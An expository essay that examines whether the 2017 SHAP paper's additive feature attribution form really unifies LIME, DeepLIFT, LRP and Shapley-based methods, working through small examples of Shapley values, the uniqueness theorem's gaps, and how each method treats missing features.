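# Does additive feature attribution unify LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation?

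## What did the 2017 SHAP paper claim to unify?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each input feature (a word, a patch of an image, a symptom) a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

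Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing such numbers. Two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree about which features mattered most, according to a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, argued that six of the methods share one mathematical form, and that one set of scores within that form is better justified than the rest. They named those scores SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. By October 2025, Google Scholar listed more than 29,000 citations of the paper, according to van Batenburg (2025), *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

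### One prediction, one score per feature

The scores are easy to find for some models, such as the linear model f(x1, x2) = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) use in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. Both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each has a mean of 0 and on average adds nothing. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the second adds −3 × 1/3 = −1. Neither contribution depends on the value of the other feature.

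Most models are harder to explain because their features interact. Another of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's models outputs 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no features is on, and each feature is on half the time. Suppose both are on. If either one becomes unknown, the output stays at 1 because the other is still on. Testing one feature at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, which leaves the gap between this output and the model's average output of 3/4 unexplained. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that an explanation has to consider what happens when each possible subset of the features is missing.

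Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation of a prediction f(x) as a model in its own right. This explanation model, g, approximates the original model f near the input x and is simple enough to understand. It takes simplified inputs instead of x. Each simplified input is a vector z' of M ones and zeros, one for each feature, where 1 means the feature is present and 0 means it is missing.

Since f cannot read such a vector, a mapping function h_x turns it back into an input of the ordinary kind. For text, h_x might keep a word's count where z' has a 1 and set the count to zero where z' has a 0. For images, van Batenburg gives an example in which a picture of 256 by 256 pixels falls into four quadrants and h_x paints the missing ones black, so that the vector (0, 1, 1, 0) produces the picture with its top left and bottom right quadrants blacked out. The vector for the original input is x', and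 h_x(x') = x. (The preprint of the SHAP paper defines h_x in the opposite direction, from input to vector. The conference version uses the direction given here.)

A coalition is a set of features treated as present while the rest are treated as missing. The value function v(S) = f(h_x(z')) gives the model's output for coalition S, where z' has ones for the members of S and zeros elsewhere. M features form 2^M coalitions, so four quadrants form 16.

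Definition 1 of the SHAP paper can now be stated. An additive feature attribution method is one whose explanation model is a linear function of the ones and zeros:

g(z') = φ0 + φ1 z'1 + φ2 z'2 + … + φM z'M

Here φ0 is an offset and φi is the score of feature i, which is added to the total only if the feature is present.

### The six methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, is the method behind the flu example. It switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

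*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks. The user picks a reference input r that stands for "nothing present", and one backward pass through the network divides the difference f(x) − f(r) among the neurons, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. The features' scores add up to that difference, so the offset φ0 is f(r).

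*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also runs backwards through a network but distributes the output f(x) itself, called relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such conservation constraints, so several algorithms that give different scores count as LRP.

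The other three methods already used the Shapley value, the game theory quantity that SHAP is named after. Shapley regression values come from retraining a model on every subset of the features and comparing the predictions. Shapley sampling values date back to *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010). They avoid the retraining by filling in missing features with values drawn from the data, and they use only a random sample of the comparisons. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for measuring the effect of inputs, includes a nearly identical sampling procedure.

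### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. In feature attribution, the features are the team members and v gives the earnings of every possible sub-team. If the features are added one at a time in some order, starting from none, a feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all M! orders.

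Lundberg and Lee's own small example is a sickness score that depends on two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with no symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both. A patient has both, so the output to explain is 2. With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Fever's marginal contribution | Cough's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
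| Cough first, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets a score of 1, and the two scores add up to the model's output of 2. Simpler methods give scores that don't add up to 2. Scoring each symptom by its effect on its own gives 5 and 5, and scoring each by how much the output changes when it is added to the other gives −3 and −3. The explanation model here is g(z') = z'1 + z'2, which matches the model's output for this patient but gives 1 for a patient with fever alone, where the model outputs 5.

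For more features it is quicker to group the orders by coalition. The formula is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member, and 1/3 when S has two.

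Aaron Fisher works through an example with three pieces of information in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*. An analyst puts a health worker's chance of having COVID-19 at 0.10 with no information, and at 0.98 after learning of a positive swab test, a fever and the lack of a dry cough. Learning of the fever raises the estimate by 0.10 if it comes first or second, after the news about the cough, by 0.03 if it comes second, after the swab, and by 0.05 if it comes last. The weighted average of these increases, about 0.07, is the fever's score. The swab similarly gets about 0.84 and the missing cough about −0.03, and the three scores plus the starting 0.10 add up to 0.98.

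The SHAP paper gives different weights in its Equation 8, which contains an error. Lundberg and Lee sum over coalitions z' that already include feature i, so the weight should be (|z'| − 1)! (M − |z'|)! / M!. They print |z'|! (M − |z'| − 1)! / M!, which is the weight for the coalition before i joins. For the sickness score, the printed weight for the full coalition is undefined because it requires the factorial of −1. Van Batenburg's thesis gives a case where every term is defined but the printed formula is still wrong, because the scores and the offset add up to 1 when the model's output is 2. The corrected formula there also replaces M with the number of features present in x, which matters when some are absent from the start. Fisher notes that the SHAP paper's errata acknowledge the error in Equation 8.

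### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee then ask which scores of the additive form are worth having, and propose three properties.

Local accuracy requires the offset and the scores to add up to the model's output for x, so f(x) = φ0 + Σ φi x'i. In the conference version, Lundberg and Lee also require φ0 to be the model's output when every feature is missing. Without this requirement, one could raise both symptom scores from 1 to 11, lower the offset from 0 to −20, and still get an output of 2.

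Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from x itself, such as a word that does not occur in the text. It has no effect when every feature is present, as in the sickness example.

Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its score in that model must not be smaller. Suppose a second sickness model gives 4 for both symptoms together and otherwise matches the first. Fever still adds 5 on its own, but it now subtracts only 1 when it joins cough, instead of 3. Fever's score therefore must not be lower in the second model, and its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2.

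In Theorem 1 of the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee claim that, for a given mapping function, only one additive explanation model has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. They derive this from a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young. Young's proof also used a symmetry condition, which requires two features with identical marginal contributions to get identical scores, but Lundberg and Lee argue that consistency already implies it.

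Van Batenburg and Fisher both show by counterexample that the three properties do not imply symmetry. An explanation of the sickness score that uses only the order in which fever comes first gives fever 5 and cough −3. These scores add up to 2, and neither can fall when the feature's marginal contributions rise, so the explanation meets all three properties, as does any other weighting of the orders. Only symmetry forces the equal weights that give fever and cough 1 each. Fisher is not sure that symmetry is always desirable. Doctors examine a sore arm before they X-ray it, and an explanation of their diagnosis might reasonably give that order more weight.

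The theorem holds once symmetry is added, though van Batenburg has to word the conditions so that they cover only features present in x. Otherwise symmetry can conflict with missingness. If one of two interchangeable features is absent from x, missingness sets its score to zero, symmetry then sets the other's score to zero, and the scores can fail to add up to the output.

The phrase "for a given mapping function" limits the theorem more than the missing symmetry condition does. The theorem takes the value function as fixed, though Sarpong and Commey describe it as often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution. In the sickness example, "missing" meant that the patient did not have the symptom, but it could also mean that nobody had checked. Under that second meaning, if half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other, the expected score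 is 3 when neither symptom is known, 3.5 when one is known to be present, and 2 when both are. Each symptom's Shapley value becomes −1/2. Both calculations satisfy every property for the same model and patient, but the first gives fever a positive value and the second a negative one.

### From "expectation Shapley values" to SHAP

The claim of unity appeared a year earlier, in a short workshop paper. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method and called its scores "expectation Shapley values", because the value of a coalition is the model's expected output when only the features in the coalition are known. They presented LIME's published examples, DeepLIFT and LRP as approximations of these values. In their account, LIME's examples weighted the altered inputs differently, DeepLIFT's scores were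 the expectation Shapley values of a linearized version of the network, and LRP used a different reference. They described Shapley regression values as a brute-force way to compute the exact values.

Before the longer paper came out, Shrikumar and colleagues had already credited the workshop paper with linking DeepLIFT to Shapley values. They agreed that DeepLIFT can quickly approximate Shapley values, provided that including an input means changing it from its reference value to its actual value.

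In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee reordered the argument by making the additive form Definition 1, which defines a class of six methods. The workshop paper had introduced that form as an assumption about g on the way to a formula for LIME. Of the workshop paper's three conditions, efficiency became local accuracy, monotonicity became consistency, and symmetry moved to the supplement as supposedly redundant. The 2017 paper also added a new condition, missingness. The expectation Shapley values became SHAP values. The resulting claim has three parts, each with a different kind of support.

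One part of the claim is that all six methods share a form, in which an explanation consists of an offset and one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee show this by identifying these terms in each method. For DeepLIFT the offset is the output on the reference, and for Shapley regression values it is the prediction of a model trained on no features. LIME needs a small adjustment because Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model without an offset. Two methods can share this form and still give the same feature scores of opposite sign.

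Lundberg and Lee also claim that the class has a unique best member. They infer from Theorem 1 that any method in the class that is not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, since all six methods respect missingness. The mathematics is sound once symmetry is restored and the value function is fixed. Whether these are the right properties to want is a separate question. In the reports published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer thought local accuracy too restrictive, and another called it contentious to say that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation.

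The remaining claim, that the older methods approximate the best member, is the boldest, because it would make LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP versions of a single method. It requires a particular value function, and Lundberg and Lee choose the expected output given the known features, as in the workshop paper. They then simplify this function in two steps. If the features are independent, one can average over the missing ones without regard to the known ones. If the model is also linear, one can set each missing feature to its mean. Replacing a missing feature with a typical value in this way resembles what LIME does to a patch of an image and what DeepLIFT does with its reference.

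Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression would return exact Shapley values under a different weighting of the altered inputs. DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the reference is the average input, the features are independent and the network is linear. They include LRP because Shrikumar and colleagues observed that it equals DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

LIME approximates Shapley values in a looser sense than the Shapley sampling values method does. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so enough samples bring it as close to the Shapley value as one likes. More samples do not bring LIME's scores to the Shapley values, because its regression weights the altered inputs differently. In the workshop paper's test on a decision tree with ten features, Lundberg and Lee found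 that LIME's weighting reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

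## Does the additive form rule anything out?

Definition 1 sets no condition on the scores. It requires only a linear function of the ones and zeros, and any M numbers with any offset give one. A program that returns M random numbers, without using the model or the input, is therefore an additive feature attribution method. So is a program that scores each word of a text by its length.

The definition does not include the model f. Just before it, Lundberg and Lee write that local methods try to keep g(z') close to f(h_x(z')) whenever z' is close to x'. Random scores would fail that condition, but the condition is not part of the definition. Just after the definition, they write that the scores of any matching method add up to approximately f(x), which does not follow from the definition either. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, also from 2017, describes the class as all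 methods that explain a model's output as a sum of real values, one for each feature. That description requires the scores to add up to the output, which is local accuracy.

Local accuracy changes little while the offset is free, because anyone can pick the scores first and then set φ0 = f(x) − Σφi.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call explanations that anyone could make up in this way trivial. Suppose a person knows the prediction f(x) and knows that f belongs to some family of functions. An explanation is trivial if it would be equally valid for every function in the family with the same prediction at x, so that the person cannot rule out any of them. Their two examples are an explanation produced without looking at f and an "explanation" that repeats f(x). Random scores with a balancing offset combine the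 two, since the scores are unrelated to f and the total is f(x), which the person already knew. Günther and colleagues criticize explanation algorithms, but their criticism also applies to Definition 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) guard against a similar loophole in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They call a list of scores complete if some function can recover f(x) from the scores and x, and they require that this function not be constant in the scores. Otherwise, the function could compute f(x) from x alone.

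### The offset and the rule behind the scores

In the conference version of the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee fix the offset φ0 at the output for the empty coalition, which is 0 for the sickness score. For the patient with both symptoms, scores of 100 for fever and −98 for cough still satisfy local accuracy, because they add up to 2. With the offset fixed, local accuracy is one equation in M unknown scores, so M − 1 of them remain free.

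*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes this kind of requirement as "part of the framing of the attribution problem", which is to divide the whole difference between the output for x and the output for a reference. The requirement fixes the total but not how to divide it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses one division that gives nothing to features that never change the output and splits the total equally among the rest. For the linear model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4 at (1/2, 1/3), the output equals the average output of 4, so the total is 0 and both features score 0. Their Shapley values are 1 and −1. Equal division adds up to the total and treats interchangeable features alike, but it gives the same score to every feature that has any effect in a linear model.

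Consistency excludes equal division. Consistency is a condition on pairs of models, so only a rule for producing scores can violate it, not a single list of scores. Suppose the coefficient of x2 changes from −3 to −6. The first feature's marginal contributions are still 1, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires its score to stay the same. Equal division lowers that score from 0 to −1/2, because the total falls to −1.

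A rule that always gives fever 100 and leaves the remainder to cough fails the same test. In a variant of the sickness score, fever alone gives 6, cough alone gives 5 and both together give 3. Cough's marginal contributions are 5 and −3 in both the original and the variant, so its attribution should not change, but the rule changes it from −98 to −97. The models differ only in fever's marginal contributions, which are each 1 higher in the variant.

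However, a consistent rule can also return 100 and −98. Whenever both symptoms are present, it computes the Shapley values, adds 99 to fever's and subtracts 99 from cough's. The total stays the same, and comparisons between models don't change because the rule makes the same adjustment for every model. Changing the constant can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 2. The three properties, as Lundberg and Lee state them, therefore exclude many rules, but they don't exclude any list of scores for this patient that has the right total.

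Symmetry does exclude such lists, since it leaves only 1 and 1 for fever and cough. A weaker condition, that a feature which never changes the output gets zero, also excludes 100 and −98, because the shifted rule would give fever 99 even in a model with a constant output. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) presents a result by Robert Weber on which rules remain if we drop symmetry but keep this condition, the fixed total, linearity and a monotonicity condition. They are the random order values, which allow any probabilities for the orders instead of requiring equal ones. For the sickness score, these rules can give fever any score from −3 to 5, and cough gets 2 minus that score.

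Conditions on the rule can be very strong in combination. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine local accuracy relative to a reference with the condition that a feature with no effect gets zero. These two conditions determine the scores of any model that depends on a single feature, because that feature must receive the whole difference between the model's output and its output at the reference. If the scores must also be linear in the model, then for smooth models every rule gives each feature the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the reference, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear and zero when it is exactly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider these conditions too restrictive, which is the opposite of the complaint about Definition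 1.

### What does not fit

The additive form most clearly excludes interaction terms. The function 5z'1 + 5z'2 − 8z'1z'2 reproduces all four outputs of the sickness score, but an additive model cannot include the −8z'1z'2 term. Lundberg and Lee list interaction effects and new classes of explanation model among the next steps for research. Sarpong and Commey describe one later extension, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which scores subsets of features up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, the index gives fever 5, cough 5 and the pair −8.

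An additive explanation uses M + 1 numbers to summarize the model's outputs for 2^M coalitions. That is three numbers for the four outputs of the sickness score, five for the 16 versions of an image divided into quadrants, and 11 for the 1,024 coalitions of ten features. The summary loses no information if the outputs follow an additive pattern. Otherwise, many different models get the same explanation.

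Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so the Shapley values divide the output equally among the features, whatever their values. With three features, the inputs (10, 1, 0.1) and (1, 1, 1) both give an output of 1, and every feature gets 1/3 in both cases.

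Srinivas and Fleuret point out that D scores cannot summarize even a linear model of D features, because the model has D coefficients and a constant. An offset supplies the missing number. But in a neural network each neuron has its own constant, and these do not reduce to a single offset.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that, for models made of linear pieces, no list of feature scores can in general both account for the output and stay the same throughout a region where the model follows one linear formula. Its example uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along the straight line from a reference to the input and multiplies each average by the distance that feature has moved. The model equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the scores for x1 and x2 are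 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The order of importance reverses even though the model follows 3x1 + x2 at both points.

Other kinds of explanation are not sums. An anchor, as Günther and colleagues define it, is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "x1 is at least a, and x2 lies between b and c", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input to which the model gives a different label. Some methods, such as L2X, select a subset of important features without scoring them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, included several of these selection methods in a later, broader framework.

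Some of these exclusions are easy to get around. One can write a selected subset as scores of one and zero, and a counterfactual as the change it makes to each feature, so that both become lists of M numbers and satisfy Definition 1. The rule in an anchor can't be written this way, because an interval takes two numbers per feature, and neither can an interaction term. The form thus excludes explanations that need more than one number per feature. It excludes no method that gives exactly one, as LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all do. Sarpong and Commey say much the same in neutral terms when they write that such methods share the form of g and differ in how they compute the scores.

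### Does the uniqueness theorem need the class?

A defender of Definition 1 can reply that it was meant to let one uniqueness theorem apply to all six methods, not to filter them. Lundberg and Lee observe that their three properties were familiar for the methods built on Shapley values but unknown for the others. A broad class is an advantage here, because if only one of all possible lists of M numbers has the desired properties, nobody can object that the definition excluded a rival in advance. Fitting a method into the class also requires saying what "missing" means for it. Lundberg and Lee had to interpret DeepLIFT's reference as a mapping function, which gives the output for every coalition that the theorem needs.

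This reply explains why the definition is so permissive, but the theorem turns out not to need a linear explanation model. Young's theorem in game theory concerns rules that take a game, meaning a value for every coalition with zero for the empty one, and return one number per player. Van Batenburg's corrected version for machine learning concerns rules that take a model and an input and return one number per feature. His proof runs as follows:

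1. Subtract the output for the empty coalition from the output for every other coalition, counting only the features present in x as players. The result is a game.
2. Show that consistency makes the scores depend on this game alone. Two models that yield the same game have the same marginal contributions, so their scores must be equal.
3. Show that local accuracy and consistency for explanations correspond to Young's conditions for games. Symmetry carries over in the same way.
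4. Apply Young's theorem, and give zero to the features that are absent from x.

The function g plays no role in these steps. In Lundberg and Lee's statement of the properties, it occurs once, in local accuracy, and only as g(x'), which is one of its 2^M values. The theorem doesn't depend on the other values, so it would still hold if the explanation of the sickness score gave 1,000 for a patient with fever alone. It requires only a mapping function and a rule from games to scores. The linear form does matter for Lundberg and Lee's second theorem, which is about fitting g by regression to the outputs for many coalitions.

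*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites an earlier proof that DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance, so they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Such networks have identical outputs for every coalition under any mapping function, and therefore yield the same game. The scores of DeepLIFT and LRP are thus not a function of the game, which by the second step of the theorem's proof is enough to break consistency, whether or not the methods are classed as additive.

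Other methods did not need the additive class to get a uniqueness theorem either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms, and that papers of this type usually conclude that only their own method satisfies the axioms they chose. It treats none of these axioms as absolutely necessary. If that is right, a uniqueness theorem supports a new method only to the extent that one already wants the properties the theorem assumes, whether or not the method belongs to a named class.

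### Two tests of a unification

A unification of scoring methods is informative if it excludes at least one scoring rule and if membership implies something about a method beyond what went into the description. Definition 1 meets neither condition for rules that give one number per feature, because every such rule belongs and membership implies only that the method returns a list of numbers.

Requiring local accuracy with a fixed offset would pass the first test, because it would exclude most random scores, but it could also exclude LIME. A regression that fits g to the four outputs of the sickness score with equal weights returns an offset of 2 and a score of 1 for each symptom, which add up to 4 when the patient's score is 2. Other finite weights change the size of the error but cannot remove it, because three numbers cannot reproduce these four outputs. Lundberg and Lee thus had a reason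 to make local accuracy a desirable property rather than a condition of membership.

The second test is harder to pass, even for a much narrower class of methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods whose scores add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when the model has no interactions between features, score each feature as if it were the only one. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. If the family of possible models is rich enough, using these scores is not guaranteed to beat random guessing at two common tasks: finding how to change an input to get a different outcome, and detecting that a model relies on a spurious feature.

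Günther and colleagues reach a related result with a stricter standard than triviality. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex family, where complexity measures how well a family can fit random labels. SHAP scores are not informative in this sense if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but they are if we also know that the tree is shallow.

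A unification can constrain the methods it includes and exclude others. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) group eight methods, including LIME and a SHAP estimator, as ways of approximating f near an input. They require the error measure to be zero only when g and f agree throughout the chosen neighborhood. So if f is a linear model and the altered inputs cover all possible inputs, each method must recover f. The group excludes several popular methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for image classifiers.

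## Do the methods mean the same thing by a missing feature?

A zero in z' marks a feature as missing, but Definition 1 does not settle what the model receives in that feature's place. The mapping function does, and the methods that the SHAP paper brings together use very different ones:

| Method | What takes the place of a missing feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, text | Nothing: the word's count becomes 0 |
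| LIME, images | A grey patch |
| LIME, tables | A random value from a different range of the same feature |
| DeepLIFT | The feature's value in a reference that the user picks |
| LRP | Zero, as Lundberg and Lee read the method |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing: another model, trained without the feature, makes the prediction |
| Shapley sampling values, Quantitative Input Influence | Random values, drawn separately for each missing feature |
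| SHAP, as defined | Values that occur together with the known features' values in x |
| Kernel SHAP, the software | Values from background data, a sample of ordinary inputs |

In the last three rows the model runs on many filled-in copies of the input, and v(S) is the average of its outputs.

For DeepLIFT and LRP, the right-hand column is partly Lundberg and Lee's interpretation. DeepLIFT runs the network on x and on the reference, but never on a mixture of the two, and LRP runs it only on x. Neither method uses the network's output for a coalition such as "fever present, cough missing".

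Lundberg and Lee's own SHAP values fit the idea of a mapping function only loosely. Lundberg and Lee define h_x(z') as an input with missing values, but most models cannot run on such an input, so SHAP uses an expected output instead. In general, no single input produces that expected output, so the value function defines what "missing" means here.

Even the methods built on Shapley values fill in missing features differently. Quantitative Input Influence draws each missing value separately from the data. Kernel SHAP takes all the missing values together from one row of background data, which preserves the relationships among them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, gives an example in which the model multiplies two features that are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When neither feature is known, Kernel SHAP's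 rows are (1, 1) half the time, so the average output is 1/2. Separate draws produce (1, 1) only a quarter of the time, so the average is 1/4. At the input (1, 1), each feature's attribution is therefore 1/4 with Kernel SHAP and 3/8 with separate draws.

Using a single reference involves just as much choice. Sarpong and Commey use the same product, x1 × x2, at (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0) the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, and with the reference (1, 0) they are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the reference. This choice can be useful. If a bank refuses someone a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, so the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

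### LIME for tables

LIME's treatment of tables is the oddest entry in the list. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the default software handles numerical features:

1. Cut each feature's range into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. For each altered input, pick one bin per feature at random, with equal probability.
3. Draw a value inside that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
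4. Write a 1 in z' if the bin is the one that contains the original value, and a 0 otherwise.

A feature is therefore "present" in about a quarter of the altered inputs, and a missing feature gets a value from one of the other three bins. For a categorical feature, LIME's documentation describes sampling values from the training distribution and coding a value as 1 when it matches the original.

Covert and colleagues point out that this procedure does not fully remove the feature. They require the output for a coalition to depend only on the features in it, but in LIME for tables the replacement has to come from a different bin, so it depends on the value it replaces.

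Suppose a model returns its one feature, which is spread evenly between 0 and 4, so that the bins are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. For an input of 0.5, the replacement comes from the upper three bins and averages 2.5. For an input of 3.5, it comes from the lower three and averages 1.5. The empty coalition's average output therefore differs by 1 between the two inputs. The replacements also exaggerate the scores. The inputs are 1.5 below and 1.5 above the overall average of 2, but LIME's regression compares them with 2.5 and 1.5, so it gives scores of −2 and 2.

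LIME also defines a present feature loosely. Covert and colleagues treat LIME as agreeing with f when every feature is present. In Garreau and von Luxburg's account, however, marking a feature as present (1) guarantees only that its value comes from the same bin as the input's value, because the software redraws it within that bin. They prove that, with many samples, the scores depend only on which bins the input falls in. If 0.1 and 0.9 share a bin, LIME gives them the same explanation, even for a model that simply returns its input.

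### A copied feature

The most disputed difference is between SHAP's definition and its software. The definition uses a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share x's values on the known features. Kernel SHAP instead keeps the known values from x and fills in the rest from background data, even if that combination never occurs.

Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, x2 is an exact copy of x1 in all the data, and both have a mean of 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

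| Known features | Conditional expectation | Background average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

The two columns differ only where x2 is known and x1 is not. When x2 is 1, x1 must also be 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. The background average sets x2 to 1 but lets x1 take its usual values regardless of x2, which gives an average output of 0. In the conditional column, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 1/2. In the background column, x1 adds 1 in both orders and x2 adds 0.

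The other methods in the table at the start of this section split in a similar way. Retraining gives x1 and x2 1/2 each if the models learn to predict x1, because a model trained on x2 alone predicts x1 perfectly. DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because nothing connects x2 to the output. LIME for tables also gives x2 zero apart from sampling noise, as Garreau and von Luxburg prove for any feature that the model does not use.

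Both pairs of scores are Shapley values, but of different games. The uniqueness theorem applies to a given mapping function, so we cannot use it to choose between the two pairs.

The rule that an ineffective feature scores zero does not exclude 1/2 for x2. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the conditions in these theorems apply to v, and under conditional expectations v changes when x2 becomes known, even though f never changes with x2. They conclude that the number of available versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". This slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem remains true for each value function.

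One can still fit the versions into a single definition. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional-expectation Shapley values, under some distribution of the features, can match Shapley values with a fixed reference to any desired accuracy. In one such distribution, each feature independently takes its reference value almost always and its value in x otherwise. The missing features then almost certainly equal their reference values, whatever values the other features take. This makes the fixed reference a special case of SHAP's definition, but only by assuming a distribution that the data do not have.

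### Conditional or background averages?

In real data features are usually correlated, so the two value functions differ, and researchers disagree about which version is correct.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend background averages with a causal argument. Real-world quantities may influence one another in unknown ways, but a program's inputs certainly cause its output. To measure the effect of one input, x1, one sets x1 to a value and leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, which gives the background average. Conditioning on x1 also shifts the distribution of every feature correlated with x1, so the effects of those features get mixed into x1's score. On this view, the background average that Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the right quantity, and they were wrong to define SHAP by the conditional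 expectation. Better estimates of that expectation would therefore make SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. They take a feature's correct score to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the background version gives scores closer to this. This is weak evidence because, for a linear model, the background version calculates exactly that formula. The experiments show that the two versions differ, but not which one is right.

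Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. They then computed conditional scores, estimating the conditional expectations by averaging over training patients who matched on the known features. The seven unused features still received nonzero scores. An auditor using such scores to check that a model ignores a feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

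Their method also has a problem with fine-grained data. If no other patient shares this patient's exact value for any feature, such as blood pressure or body mass index, then knowing any one feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each order gets the whole difference from the average and the rest get nothing, so all features score the same after averaging over the orders. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten features equal scores. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be. This objection applies to one way of estimating the conditional expectation, though Sundararajan and Najmi expect other ways to give different results too.

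The main objection to background averages is that they require running the model on inputs that cannot occur. In the copied-feature example, x1 and x2 are always equal, but the background average mixes an x2 of 1 with other values of x1, where the model's behaviour can be arbitrary. For example, f = 101x1 − 100x2 gives the same output as f = x1 for every input in the data, but its background scores are 101 and −100 instead of 1 and 0. The conditional scores are 1/2 and 1/2 for both functions.

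Kumar and colleagues describe how others have exploited this weakness. A model can discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the discrimination does not show in the scores. They also see a use for crediting features the model does not use. A feature such as a postcode can stand in for race, and a score that reflects what the postcode reveals about race may help to detect this.

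However, they do not recommend conditional expectations either, and call the choice a "catch-22". An exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every coalition, which means modelling relationships between features that the model being explained may not capture. The conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features. In the sickness score example, with half of all patients having a fever and half a cough, independently, the conditional scores for a patient with both were −1/2 each. If the records list the cough twice and the model ignores the second entry, the predictions stay the same, but at least one cough entry now comes before fever in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Fever's score falls to −5/6, and the two cough entries get −1/12 each, or −1/6 together. Under background averages, the second entry would score zero and the other scores would stay at −1/2.

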